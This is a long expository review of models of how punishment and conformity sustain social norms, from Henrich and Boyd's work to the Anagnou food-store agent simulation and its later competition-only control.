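Much depends on that condition about the punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, object to the usual ways of meeting it. Some theorists assume that a state does the punishing, but states have not always existed, and they play little part in many small societies that cooperate well. Others assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but even a small loss brings the problem back. Still others assume that people punish non-punishers, then those who don't punish non-punishers, and so on forever, which seems to Henrich and Boyd "like a mathematical trick".

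They propose instead that people have a slight tendency to copy whatever most others do. In their model, groups of N people play one round of a cooperation game followed by a fixed number of punishment stages. At stage 1, people can punish defectors. At stage 2, they can punish those who didn't punish at stage 1, and so on. At each stage, a separate trait that people acquire by imitation determines what they do. People who mean to cooperate or punish fail with a small probability e. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by φ and the target's by ρ.

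Let x be the share of people with the cooperative or punishing version of a trait. It changes from one round of imitation to the next by

x(1 − x)[(1 − α)βΔb + α(2x − 1)]

where Δb is how much more that version earns than the alternative, and β scales this difference to lie between −1 and 1. The number α is the weight that people give to copying the majority instead of the successful. If α were 1, only x(1 − x)(2x − 1) would remain, which is the equation for drivers choosing a side of the road. So conformist copying adds a bit of the driving game to every trait, and whichever version is already common gets a push.

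Weak conformity can't sustain cooperation on its own. Without punishment, α, the strength of conformity, has to exceed 0.5 to outweigh the cost of cooperating. Henrich and Boyd reject such a high value because it would stop any new practice from spreading, however useful.

Punishing is much easier to save, because people seldom have to do it. Suppose there are 20 people, mistakes happen 1% of the time, punishing costs 1 and being on the receiving end costs 3. If everyone means to cooperate, there are about 0.2 accidental defections per round, and a punisher earns only about 0.2 points less than somebody who never punishes. Stage 2 punishment is rarer still, since somebody has to defect by mistake and somebody else has to fail to respond. The smallest α that keeps the last stage of punishment going is about eφ/ρ if there is one stage, and each extra stage multiplies it by Ne:

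| Last stage of punishment | Whom people punish at that stage | Smallest α needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody | 0.5 |
| 1 | Defectors | 0.0033 |
| 2 | Those who let defectors off | 0.0007 |
| 3 | Those who let non-punishers off | 0.0001 |

Once the last stage is stable, self-interest is enough to sustain the earlier stages and cooperation. People punish at stage 2 because they would suffer at stage 3 if they didn't. They punish at stage 1 because they would otherwise suffer at stage 2, and they cooperate because they would otherwise suffer at stage 1.

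Henrich and Boyd emphasise that any conformist tendency above zero is sufficient if there are enough stages of punishment. That holds only where mistakes are rare enough that a typical group has fewer than one per round. In a group of 1,000 with the same error rate, somebody almost always defects by accident, so extra stages barely reduce the conformist weight α needed. The α needed with only stage 1 punishment doesn't depend on group size, though. With these costs, a 1% weight on copying the majority would be enough, and nobody would have to punish non-punishers.

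Henrich and Boyd present their model as an explanation of cooperation, but it also applies to other behaviours. Each cooperator creates a benefit B that the whole group shares, including defectors. B therefore cancels out when a cooperator's payoff is compared with a defector's, and it appears in none of the conditions for stability. Henrich and Boyd assume that B is greater than the cost of cooperating, C, but if B were zero, the same conformity and punishments would keep the behaviour in place even though it benefited nobody.

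Punishers can also lose less by acting together. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe that people often gang up on free-riders, whereas earlier models had each punisher acting alone. In their model, as described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, group members first signal that they are willing to punish, which also serves as a warning, and they punish only if enough members signal. Each of the m punishers then loses k/m^a points, where a is greater than 1 because an outnumbered target can do little harm in return. If k is 1 and a is 2, a lone punisher loses 1 point, while five punishers lose 0.04 each, or 0.2 in total.

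Coordination therefore makes it easier for punishers to become established while they are rare, because if too few agents are willing to punish, the willing ones lose only the payoff it takes to signal. In later models that let free-riders coordinate too, cooperators who punish together can invade a population of defectors who don't punish, but not one whose defectors jointly punish cooperators, so the behaviour that lasts depends on which side organised first.

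Punishers can also lighten their burden by using a sanction that saves them resources. In a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, people decide whether to contribute to a common project, then help one another over a long period, refusing help to anyone who didn't contribute. Refusing help uses none of the punisher's resources, so there is no burden of enforcement to leave to others. Sripada notes that communities can use this kind of exclusion against people who eat a forbidden food just as well as against free-riders.

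### Why bystanders have to take part

In all these models, people punish offences against others as well as against themselves. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, prove that a strategy has to include this to be uniformly stable when people interact repeatedly in pairs. A uniformly stable strategy can stay common however the population adjusts, for example by imitating the best performer or by changing only slowly.

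The argument starts with tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Suppose nearly everyone plays it in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A few people play a more tolerant version that retaliates only after two defections in a row. Since everyone cooperates, the two strategies behave identically. Then a newcomer arrives and defects in the first round but plays tit for tat afterwards. The newcomer and a tit-for-tat player take turns exploiting each other, so each averages 2.5 per round. A tolerant player loses the first round to the newcomer and then earns 3 in every later round. Tolerant players now have the highest total, and if everyone imitates the best performer, the whole population becomes tolerant.

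Bendor and Swistak show that in any nontrivial two-person game, if the future matters enough, no strategy that responds only to a partner's conduct within the pair is uniformly stable. A stable strategy has to punish players who tolerate a newcomer, then punish anyone who fails to punish those players, and so on without end.

People can keep track of all this with one simple rule. Everyone starts as a friend and remains one by cooperating with all friends and defecting against all foes. Anyone who does otherwise becomes a foe for good. People need to remember only who is currently in good standing, and gossip supplies most of that information. Bendor and Swistak call this strategy conformity. Exile need not be permanent, since a rule that readmits offenders once they have lost as much as they gained can also be uniformly stable.

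The result about necessity depends on a demanding definition of stability. Bendor and Swistak show that no strategy that responds only within the pair is stable under every way of adjusting, including the harsh one in which everybody copies the winner. Such a strategy may still last a long time in a population where people change their behaviour slowly or for other reasons.

A stable norm can involve any amount of cooperation above zero. A population can settle on cooperating in every round, every other round or one round in a hundred, and punish departures from whichever schedule it has adopted. Only complete defection is ruled out, because people who already treat everyone as badly as they can have no harsher treatment left for an offender.

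Even this kind of norm is vulnerable to neutral drift. In a population where everyone conforms, unconditional cooperators do as well as enforcers and may increase by chance. Bendor and Swistak reply that once a defector appears, cooperators who fail to respond to it are identified as foes. They concede that the norm could fall if unconditional cooperators took over before any defector appeared, but consider this unlikely because drift is slow. Such drift did make the metanorm collapse in Galan and Izquierdo's runs, but usually only after hundreds of thousands of generations.

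### Why a better rule may fail to spread

Punishment can hold a bad rule in place even after some people discover a better one, because they discover it a few at a time.

Suppose m members of the earlier group of 20 follow a new rule while the others keep to the old one. Each side punishes the other, and each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1 and the target's by 0.5. A follower of the new rule therefore loses 0.6 for each of its 20 − m opponents, while a follower of the old rule loses 0.6 for each of its m opponents. The new rule does better only when more than half the group follows it. Any benefit it brings to the whole group goes to both sides equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

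A private advantage helps a new rule take hold. If the rule saves each of its followers 5 points, a lone reformer still loses 11.4 points to gain 5, and five followers are too few. Six are enough, since they finish with −3.4 points each against −3.6 for the others.

Bendor and Swistak quantify this for their own game. With the payoffs above, a fully cooperative norm is stable against invasions of nearly one-third of the population. If a share x of the population follows the norm, followers earn 3 from one another and 1 from each invader, for an average of 1 + 2x. The most dangerous invaders earn 1 from followers and at best 5 from exploiting other invaders, for an average of at most 5 − 4x. Followers therefore earn more than invaders when x is above two-thirds.

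A norm of cooperating only in every other round earns its followers an average of 2 from one another. They average 1 + x overall, and the norm needs four-fifths of the population. It is stable too, but an invasion of just over one-fifth could upset it. Bendor and Swistak prove more generally that efficient norms can withstand larger invasions than inefficient ones, and they expect populations to drift towards efficient norms in the long run. So punishment can hold many norms in place, but very long simulation runs should end on efficient ones more often.

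### Competition between groups

Competition between groups can also favour better rules, because groups at different equilibria have different average payoffs. In Henrich and Boyd's model, universal defection without punishment is an equilibrium too, and nothing inside a group moves it to cooperation.

With the costs in the table, one stage of punishment, and a cooperation cost of 10, each member loses about 1.4 points a round to mistakes and the punishments they provoke. If cooperation brings each member 15 points, members of a cooperative group earn about 3.6, compared with zero in a group where nobody cooperates. If the same behaviour brings no benefit, they earn about −11.4. Each group would be stable on its own, but the last would do badly next to any neighbouring group.

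Richer groups may grow faster or win wars, but Henrich and Boyd put more emphasis on imitation. People who copy the successful will copy members of better-off groups nearby, so a useful norm can spread from a single group. This works only if conformity and punishment are strong enough to keep groups different while people move between them. Punishment also makes selection between groups easier. In a 2003 study, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson noted that cooperators have the same disadvantage relative to defectors however rare defectors are, whereas a punisher's extra disadvantage shrinks as defectors disappear. Fairly weak competition between groups can then keep punishers common.

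Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argue that no existing alternative to cultural group selection, in which competition between groups favours some norms over others, is clearly a complete explanation of human cooperation. Critics answer that its supporters have paid too little attention to self-interest and power within groups, which can also produce norms that appear to benefit the group. Either way, competition between groups acts on rules that punishment has already stabilised, and it should make them less varied. Simulations with one isolated population per run, such as the food-store model, have no such competition, so their norms should vary more from run to run than norms vary among neighbouring human societies.

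### Do people enforce harmful rules?

*The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) uses a different argument to show that norms can be stable even when they lower both individual and group payoffs. Whether people would actually enforce such a norm is a question for experiments.

Klaus Abbink, Lata Gangadharan and colleagues tested this in *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (2017). In the usual public goods game, players put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally, so contributing costs the contributor but helps the group. Here, a contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group. For example, if the pot shrank every dollar to 80 cents and four people shared it, a contributor would get back 20 cents and the group would be 20 cents poorer. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, and the group earned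 less as a result.

In a second experiment, most participants rated contributing nothing as socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was available. This explains why the punishers acted as they did, but it limits what the result can show about arbitrary norms, because participants probably brought the idea that one ought to contribute from situations where contributing helps. The result is good evidence that people will enforce a rule after it has stopped being useful, but it doesn't show groups of strangers settling on different rules from the same starting conditions, as the simulated populations do.

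The evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation is thinner outside the laboratory. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, finds no evidence that it does so in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists have studied. Guala adds that economic and social historians typically find institutions that coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome for those who punish. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, most conflicts are between close relatives and regular partners, who generally prefer reconciliation to revenge. When people with few shared interests fall out, they more often withdraw or move away than punish.

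Sripada reads the ethnographic record very differently, and reports that every human group uses physical punishment, exclusion and damage to reputation to enforce its norms. The two disagree partly about what counts as a burden on the punisher. Gossip takes little effort, but Sripada argues that gossips still risk a backlash from the people they criticise, and treats even a raised eyebrow as punishment if it conveys blame. Guala is concerned with a narrower kind of punishment, in which individuals use their own resources, without coordination, to discipline others. In *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), a reply to commentators, Guala accepts that people have the motive to punish and that missing evidence doesn't rule out an effect, but holds that nobody has demonstrated one outside the laboratory. Coordinated punishment has some field support, and Scientific American mentions the raiding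 parties of the Turkana, herders in East Africa.

If Guala is right, models in which uncoordinated individuals punish at their own cost poorly describe how most human norms survive. The inequality in the sketch would still hold, because it depends on how much an offender loses, not on who bears the cost of punishing. A village council that can fine people 10 points can hold them to any rule that costs less than 10 points to follow, including a useless one.

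## How does a shared limit on consumption evolve?

In the food-store model, each agent enforces its own sanction threshold, with no central authority or agreed fine, so a population starts out with a hundred different limits. Anagnou and colleagues built it this way because most earlier models gave agents a choice between separate acts, such as cooperating and defecting, whereas many real norms concern an amount, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation or how much to take from a common supply.

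### One round

At the start, the store holds 1,000 units of food and each of the 100 agents has 10 units of energy. The program draws every agent's bite size, sanction threshold and sanction strength at random between 0 and 1. In each round, the agents take turns in a new random order.

On its turn, an agent first eats, moving its bite from the store to its own energy total. If the store is empty, it gets nothing. It then checks what the ten agents before it in the queue took. If one of them took more than the agent's threshold, the agent punishes it. The offender loses energy equal to the punisher's sanction strength, and the punisher loses a tenth of that. Every agent also loses 0.01 units per round. Agents below 0 energy then die, those above 10 copy themselves, and the program adds 100 units to the store. Each trait of a copy has a 10% chance of changing at random.

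Within a round, agents at the front of the order eat before the store runs out, and the last agent has nobody behind it to punish it. Reshuffling the order every round evens out these advantages.

Suppose one agent takes 0.8, and five of the ten agents behind it have thresholds below 0.8 and a sanction strength of 0.5. Another agent takes 0.3, which is below the thresholds of all ten of its watchers.

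| | Agent taking 0.8 | Agent taking 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| Punishment | −2.50 | 0 |
| Energy burned | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Change in one round | −1.71 | +0.29 |

Each of the five punishers uses 0.05 units of energy, so together they use 0.25 to remove 2.5 from the greedy agent. At this rate the greedy agent dies after six rounds. The modest agent's energy rises from 10 to 10.29 in the first round, and it immediately copies itself and splits its energy with the copy. Each then has a little over 5 units and needs 17 more rounds to copy itself again.

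Without punishment, the greedy agent would easily outcompete the modest one. Starting from 5 units, it would pass 10 in seven rounds, while the modest agent would need 18. Populations that compete for food but can't punish do end up taking close to the maximum.

### Why bites end up below the thresholds

Let F(b) be the share of agents whose threshold is below b, and let s be the average sanction strength. Leaving aside what it spends on punishing others, an agent with ten watchers that takes b gains on average

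b − 0.01 − 10 × s × F(b)

per round. If s is 0.5, raising the bite by 0.1 pays only when fewer than 2% of agents have thresholds in the range it crosses. Say thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 then crosses a fifth of them, which costs 1.0 units for a gain of 0.1. Agents that take less than 0.4 miss out on food that nobody would punish them for eating. Selection therefore gathers the population just below the strictest thresholds.

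This gives a strict minority a lot of influence. If 10% of agents have a threshold of 0.2 and the rest have 0.6, an agent taking 0.2 gains 0.19 per round. An agent taking 0.6 eats more, but on average one of its ten watchers is strict, so it gains only 0.09. If only 5% of agents were strict, taking 0.6 would gain 0.34 and be the better policy. The tipping point is 8%, so a difference of a few percentage points in the share of strict agents can decide whether a population settles near 0.2 or near 0.6.

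The strength of each sanction also matters. If it averaged 0.05, ten punishers together would take only 0.5 from an agent that consumed 1.0. That agent would gain 0.49 per round, compared with 0.29 for one that respected a limit of 0.3. Anagnou and colleagues later gave a similar explanation, that outcomes vary because an agent can eat a lot and absorb the punishment or eat little and avoid it, and many combinations in between are workable.

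The first few rounds strongly affect which combination a population ends up with. With random traits, an average agent takes 0.5, loses about 2.5 to punishment and spends about 0.25 punishing others, so it would run out of energy within five rounds if nothing changed. An agent taking b escapes all ten watchers with probability (1 − b)^10, which is 35% when b is 0.1 but under 3% when b is 0.3. Only about 11 of the 100 agents are expected to get through the first round unpunished. The successful agents multiply, and their copies inherit whatever thresholds and sanction strengths they happened to have, which differ from run to run.

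The results fit this account. In the noise-free runs, punishment spiked at the start, which Anagnou and colleagues attribute to the variety of limits, and then declined as the agents became more alike. The averages of all three traits settled at values that differed from run to run. Within populations, only bite size clearly converged, while the spread of thresholds and sanction strengths didn't always shrink, so only bite size passes both parts of their test for a norm.

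The rules suggest why. Once every agent takes less than 0.4, an agent with a threshold of 0.5 behaves the same as one with a threshold of 0.9, and neither ever uses its sanction strength, so selection does not act on either trait. The agents share a limit in practice, but they would react quite differently if an agent broke it.

### Whether the limit stays put

None of the 100 noise-free runs in the published version moved away from its consumption limit over 500 rounds, which Anagnou and colleagues took as a sign of very stable norms. A bug in the mutation step probably contributed to this stability. The program should have moved a mutated trait up or down by a random amount, but the code swapped the trait's upper and lower bounds and so set every mutated trait to 1.0. A mutant therefore always took the largest possible bite, and nearly everybody punished it. Mutants that took only slightly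 more than the others, such as 0.42 when the others took 0.4, never appeared.

With the bug fixed, such mutants do appear, which helps to explain why bites crept upwards in the longer reruns. A slow creep of this kind is what a more general model predicts. Yan (2023), in *How Norms Are Maintained and How They Change*, analysed norms about amounts, such as how much to tip in a restaurant. Individuals in the model meet in random pairs. Someone whose behaviour is x and whose partner's is y earns a payoff W, where

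ln W = −(x − y)²/2S − (x − θ)²/2D

The first term is the social penalty for differing from the partner. The second is the effect of the behaviour regardless of what others do, and θ is the amount that would be best without the social penalty. Large values of S and D weaken these effects. The next generation imitates successful individuals, with small errors.

The social penalty grows with the square of the difference from the average, so a tiny deviation is barely penalized. Suppose everybody is one unit away from θ, S is 1 and D is 100, which makes the social penalty a hundred times stronger than the direct effect. Moving 0.1 towards θ brings a penalty of 0.005 and a gain of 0.001, while moving 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.00005 and a gain of 0.0001, so only the smaller step is beneficial. The population then shifts slightly, everybody is judged against the new average, and another tiny step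 becomes beneficial. If copying errors keep the variance at 0.1, the average covers half the distance to θ in about 750 generations. Stronger social pressure slows this down but cannot stop it, and the population ends up at θ wherever it started.

Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, conclude that norms in human societies are probably less arbitrary than researchers have assumed. Boyd and Richerson had argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise anything. The two conclusions differ because people can depart slightly from a continuous norm, such as a limit on consumption, whereas there is no small step between eating shellfish and not eating it.

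The food-store model differs from Yan's in that its agents punish only those who take too much. Yan also examined one-sided penalties and found that they can hold a population away from θ, but at the same place whatever the starting point. A second difference seems more likely to allow arbitrary limits. In the food-store model the threshold is a separate trait that can stay the same while bites increase, whereas in Yan's model people judge others by their own behaviour, so the standard changes whenever behaviour does. Punishment in the food-store model also doesn't depend on the size of the excess, so an agent that exceeds a threshold by 0.001 loses as much as one that exceeds it by 0.5.

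If people respond to amounts in steps, a norm about amounts can behave like a choice between two options. Yan grouped amounts into categories and let people ignore differences within a category. A group could then keep a norm close to its original one despite steady immigration from a group with another norm, but only if the categories were wide, at nearly twice the population's standard deviation. In the food-store model, however, each agent has its own threshold. When these thresholds differ a lot, the steps average out into a slope, and bites can grow gradually.

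If the creep continues, the runs may all end in the same place. The resting points would then not be arbitrary, and the differences between runs would reflect only how far each had got, as with Axelrod's five runs of the norms game. The corrected runs stopped after 10,000 rounds, which is too soon to tell whether this would happen.

### What happens when agents make mistakes

So far every agent has taken exactly its bite size and applied exactly its threshold. The 2023 experiment was mainly meant to test what happens when agents are less exact. Anagnou and colleagues gave each agent three more traits, which set the amount of noise in its bite size, threshold and sanction strength. Each time an agent eats or punishes, the program draws the actual value from a bell curve centred on the trait, with the noise as its standard deviation. The noise can stand for clumsy behaviour or misjudging what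 others did. Noise traits started between 0 and 0.5 and could evolve anywhere between 0 and 1.

Most noisy populations had about 20 agents, and only a handful came close to the thousands that noise-free populations reached. Average bite sizes in noisy populations kept changing, and many runs that had settled on small bites later jumped to large ones. About 5% of agents in noisy populations were hypocrites, meaning that they punished others for taking less than they took themselves, compared with almost none in noise-free populations. Punishment faded after the first rounds in noise-free runs but never stopped in noisy ones.

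Mistakes can do a lot of damage. Suppose every agent takes 0.3 on average and has a threshold of 0.5. Without noise, nobody punishes anybody. With a noise of 0.25 on both traits, the bite exceeds the watcher's threshold in 29% of encounters, because the bite was unusually large, the threshold unusually low, or both. With ten watchers, an agent is punished nearly three times per round on average. At a strength of 0.5, these punishments take away 1.4 units, several times what the agent ate.

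Such a population shrinks but may not die out. When fewer than eleven agents remain, each has fewer than ten watchers, so each loses less per round. With these numbers, gains from eating and losses from punishment balance at around five agents. They would balance at a larger population if there were less noise or weaker punishment.

Food doesn't limit these small populations. The store gains 100 units per round, and 20 agents taking 0.5 each use 10. Together they burn only 0.2, and copying divides energy without creating any, so once a population stops growing, nearly everything it eats must be used up in punishment. Without punishment, 100 units per round could keep 10,000 agents alive. Anagnou and colleagues chose a generous food supply to study noise under easy conditions, so we can't conclude much from the results about mistakes when food is scarce. Food probably did become scarce in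 the noise-free runs, because 100 units provide only 333 bites of 0.3 and the populations reached the thousands.

In the published results, noisy populations also took larger bites, averaging about 0.9 when the initial noise ranged up to 1. This difference disappeared when Anagnou and colleagues reran the simulation with the bug fixed. The faulty program had been setting mutated bites to 1.0, and chance can easily make such mutants common in a population of 20. The differences in population size, punishment and hypocrisy remained, and the last two grew. Anagnou and colleagues had explained the larger bites by arguing that agents facing punishment whatever they do might as well eat as much as they can. They contrasted this with the "madman theory", on which an unpredictable opponent makes people more careful. But in the example, an agent that took 0.8 instead of 0.3 would be punished eight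 times per round instead of three and would lose an extra 2.6 units to gain 0.5, so noise weakens the incentive to hold back without removing it.

Perceptual errors can destroy a limit in another way when punishers depend on one another. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, imagine two governments that want to impose sanctions on a third if it has killed more than 1% of its civilians. Each estimates the share killed for itself, and neither wants to act alone. Imposing sanctions might be worth 4 to a government if the other does so too and 0 if it doesn't, while holding back might be worth 2 if the other acts and 4 if it doesn't. If a government's estimate is only just above 1%, there is an even chance that the other's is below. Acting is then worth 2 on average and holding back is worth 3. So the government holds back, which effectively raises the limit a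 little, and the same reasoning then applies to the higher limit. In simulations of such games, the limit usually kept moving until everybody always imposed sanctions or nobody ever did. A ban on a type of weapon doesn't break down this way, because a government that finds traces of the weapon can be fairly confident that the other has found them too.

Punishers in the food-store model lose 0.05 whether or not anyone joins in, so this mechanism doesn't operate there. Hoffman and colleagues accept that limits on amounts can survive when the payoff from punishing doesn't depend on what other punishers do. Where people need others to join them in punishing, as Guala thinks is common in small societies, limits on amounts should be rarer than the food-store model suggests, and outright bans more common.

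### Why the noise doesn't evolve away

Selection did not remove noise in the 34 populations that Anagnou and colleagues ran for 5,000 rounds, although populations with little noise do much better and an agent needs only noise traits of zero to be noise-free. The populations that grew large had mostly started with low noise by luck. Noise in sanction strength rose in those runs, to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the most successful populations, and the researchers wondered whether evolution favoured it. The 100 corrected runs of 10,000 rounds show no such rise, so it was probably another effect of setting mutated traits to 1.0.

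They offer several explanations for why the noise persists. Noise mainly harms the population as a whole, so removing it might require competition between populations, and each run contains only one population. An individual might benefit from being unpredictable if that helps it avoid punishment. An agent that becomes more precise also gains little while the agents around it are still erratic. They add that drift can outweigh weak selection in such small populations.

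The rules suggest that these explanations fit some kinds of noise better than others. Noise in sanction strength makes some punishments harsher and others milder but barely changes the average, so selection should hardly affect it. Noise in the threshold makes an agent punish neighbours that did nothing unusual. The neighbour loses 0.5 each time and the punisher only 0.05, so the punisher has little to gain by becoming more accurate. Noise in bite size, however, harms the agent itself. In the example above, an agent that took exactly 0.3 every time, while everyone else stayed erratic, would be punished about 2.1 times per round instead of 2.9. This would save it 0.37 units, more than it eats.

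Selection should therefore reduce noise in bite size, at least in populations large enough that chance does not outweigh selection. In the corrected runs, this noise fell over time in populations of more than 1,000, but not across all runs combined. Anagnou and colleagues interpret the fall as a side effect of looking only at successful runs. In their view, the noise happened to drift downwards in some populations, and those populations grew. That may be right, but selection within large populations would produce the same pattern. Two experiments they propose would help distinguish the explanations. One keeps the population at a fixed size, and the other adds noise to one trait at a time.

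Tolerance is less likely to end the punishment in the food-store model than in a game where the same two players keep meeting. Anagnou and colleagues cite 1991 work by Bendor, Kramer and Stout, in which generous strategies did best in a noisy prisoner's dilemma because they avoided rounds of mutual recrimination. In that game, a player who overlooks a mistake keeps a good relationship with the same partner. In the food-store model, a tolerant agent saves the 0.05 it would have lost by punishing, but the much larger benefit goes to the agent it spares. That agent may be behind a different agent in the queue next round and punish that one as before.

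### Tight and loose cultures

Anagnou and colleagues connect their noise traits to the distinction between tight and loose cultures, which the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues drew in 2006. Tight cultures have many clear norms and punish violations severely, while loose cultures have vaguer norms and milder punishments. Gelfand's group also found that cultures tend to tighten in response to threats, which helps them cope. In the simulation, noise represents vagueness. The model splits severity into the sanction threshold, which sets how readily agents punish, and sanction strength, which sets how hard they punish. On this reading, the simulation suggests that vague norms can persist even though societies with clear ones do better.

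The comparison is only partly convincing. People in loose cultures tolerate deviance, but the noisy populations punished far more than the noise-free ones. In that respect, the noisy populations resemble a society with strict enforcers and no clear rules, which is neither tight nor loose. The simulated populations also faced no outside threat, so they couldn't have tightened in response to one.

Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, modelled the response to hardship directly. They define tightness as how closely people's actions match widely held beliefs. In their model, pairs of players decide whether to help with a shared task, such as clearing snow from a driveway, and also state what they think is right. Players get material payoffs, plus satisfaction from agreeing with others and from acting on their own stated beliefs.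 Players imitate those who are more successful, and in some versions they also copy the weight those players give to each kind of satisfaction.

Tightness does evolve in this model. It can increase when players must give up more of their payoff to cooperate, but the population may also split into two groups with different beliefs and different rates of cooperation. This differs from the food-store result partly because players here benefit personally from conforming. An agent in the food-store model may escape some punishment by becoming more predictable, but it gets no reward for predictability itself, and its neighbours get most of the benefit of a precise threshold.

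## What changes when agents compete but cannot punish?

Every population in the 2023 food-store model could punish, so those runs can't show that punishment caused the differences between them. Populations might have settled on different amounts even without punishment, because each began with a different random mix of agents. Anagnou, Polani and Salge added a control to the later version of the model, in which agents cannot punish and affect one another only by eating from the same store. In the other condition, agents can punish anyone who takes more than the punisher tolerates. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times, with 2,000 rounds per run.

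The punishing populations ended up eating different amounts, while nearly all the competing populations ended up eating close to the most the program allows. The contrast is large, but the published figures don't make clear how alike the agents within a punishing population became.

### A leaner world

The later version differs from the 2023 model in more than the control condition:

| Setting | 2023 model | Later version |
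| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy an agent burns per round | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Food added per round | 100, constant | 10 on average, moving between 0 and 20 in a cycle of 200 rounds |
| Damage from one punishment | An evolving trait between 0 and 1 | Fixed at 0.6 |
| Accidental death | None | 1% chance per round |
| Size of a mutation | Variance of 0.1 intended; the bug set the trait to 1.0 | Standard deviation of 1 |
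| How much an agent eats | Its bite size, plus noise in some runs | Its bite size, adjusted by an evolving response to mood |
| Runs per condition | 34 or 100 | 1,000 |
| Rounds per run | 500 to 10,000 | 2,000 |

Both versions have the same starting numbers, number of watchers (ten), punisher's share of the damage, energy an agent needs to copy itself and chance of mutation (10%).

Food is much scarcer in the later version. The 2023 store took in enough each round to replace what 10,000 agents burned, while the later one takes in enough for about 100 on average. It takes in about 16 units a round during the richer half of the cycle, enough for 160 agents, and about 3.6 during the poorer half, enough for 36. A population that grows to fit the richer half will starve in the poorer half unless it has food left in the store.

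At the standard damage of 0.6, only 187 of the 1,000 punishing populations survived, so the figures for punishment come from fewer than a fifth of the populations that started. The two conditions share every other setting, which makes the comparison fair. Comparing the 2023 results with the later ones is riskier because many settings changed at once.

### Why competition ends in one place

Suppose 50 agents queue in random order for the 10 units of food that arrive in an average round, and the store is otherwise empty. If each takes 0.5 units, the food runs out after 20 agents, so each agent has a 40% chance of eating and gets 0.2 units per round on average. An agent that takes 1.0 unit has about the same chance of eating but gets about 0.4 units on average. It copies itself faster, so larger bites spread.

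Once every agent takes 1.0 units, there is only enough food for ten of them. Each has a 20% chance of eating, so average intake is back to 0.2 units per round. An agent that returned to taking 0.5 would average only 0.1 units per round. It burns exactly that much, so on average it would save nothing toward copying itself.

When food is short, an agent's average intake is roughly proportional to its bite size, whatever the others take. Selection therefore increases bite size from any starting mix until it reaches the maximum allowed.

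*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) compares competition without punishment to the race for speed among firms that trade shares by computer. The firm that reacts first to a price change takes the profit, so each firm has a reason to be slightly faster than its rivals. On the route between Chicago and New York, a new fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. The speed of light sets a limit, but without rivals no firm would spend money approaching it. A market of slow firms wouldn't last, because the first firm to invest in speed would win and the others could not punish it. Anagnou and Salge use the term "social scaffolding" for a social process like this, which pushes every group to the same outcome.

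The limit on bite size also affects the measurements. Without it, bites in the food-store model would keep growing, faster in some runs than in others. After 2,000 rounds, one population might average 3 units and another 6, so the between-run spread would be large even though no population had a rule of any kind. Competing populations look alike at the end partly because the program caps bites at the same size in every run.

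### Why punishment leaves several possibilities

With damage fixed at 0.6 per punishment, an agent does equally well by taking 0.4 and escaping punishment, taking 0.7 and meeting a punisher every other round, or taking 1.0 and meeting one every round. Each strategy leaves it 0.4 units, before subtracting the 0.1 it burns. The researchers attribute the variety of outcomes to this trade-off. Agents that compete but cannot punish don't face it, because they gain only by eating more.

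A trade-off can't be the whole explanation, however, because it can have a single best solution. Suppose the program took 0.6 units from any agent that ate more than 0.5. An agent would keep 0.5 if it took 0.5, but only 0.4 if it took 1.0, so selection would bring the population to 0.5 in every run. In the punishment condition, the agents themselves decide what to punish, and their thresholds differ from run to run. As in the 2023 model, a strict minority can decide the outcome. When nobody objects to bites of 0.4, an agent does better taking 0.4 than 1.0 only if more than a tenth of the population objects to the larger bite.

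The researchers also varied the damage, which gives further evidence that punishment causes the variety. These are some of the results, with both kinds of spread measured on the amount eaten:

| Damage from one punishment | Surviving populations out of 1,000 | Within-run figure | Between-run figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 782 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 340 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 187 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
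| 1.0 | 125 | 0.067 | 0.025 |

Without punishment, the between-run figure is 0.002. Even the mildest punishment makes it about 13 times as large. This increase is less surprising given that ten punishers who each do 0.1 damage together cancel the largest possible bite.

Variation between runs falls again when punishment is harsh. The researchers suggest that fewer populations may survive, leaving less room for variation. But a small sample makes an estimate of variance less precise, not systematically lower, and with 125 populations the typical error is only about 13%. Harsh punishment may instead kill off populations whose members eat more than their neighbours tolerate, leaving surviving populations that are more alike.

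### What the spread figures measure

The main comparison uses the standard damage of 0.6. These are the figures for the amount eaten:

| | Competition only | Punishment | Listed starting value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within-run figure | 0.005 | 0.076 | 0.29 |
| Between-run figure | 0.002 | 0.038 | |

If all of these figures are in the same units, the punishing populations pass both tests for a norm. Their agents became much more alike than they were at the start, and their averages differ far more than those of the competing populations. But the researchers label the final figures as variances, while the starting value of 0.29 is a standard deviation, the square root of the starting variance of 0.083. Either the starting value is in the wrong units, or the final figures are mislabeled standard deviations.

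The two readings lead to different pictures of a punishing population, shown here as standard deviations, the typical distance from the average:

| Reading of the final figures | Among agents in one punishing population | Among the averages of punishing populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variances | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.04 |

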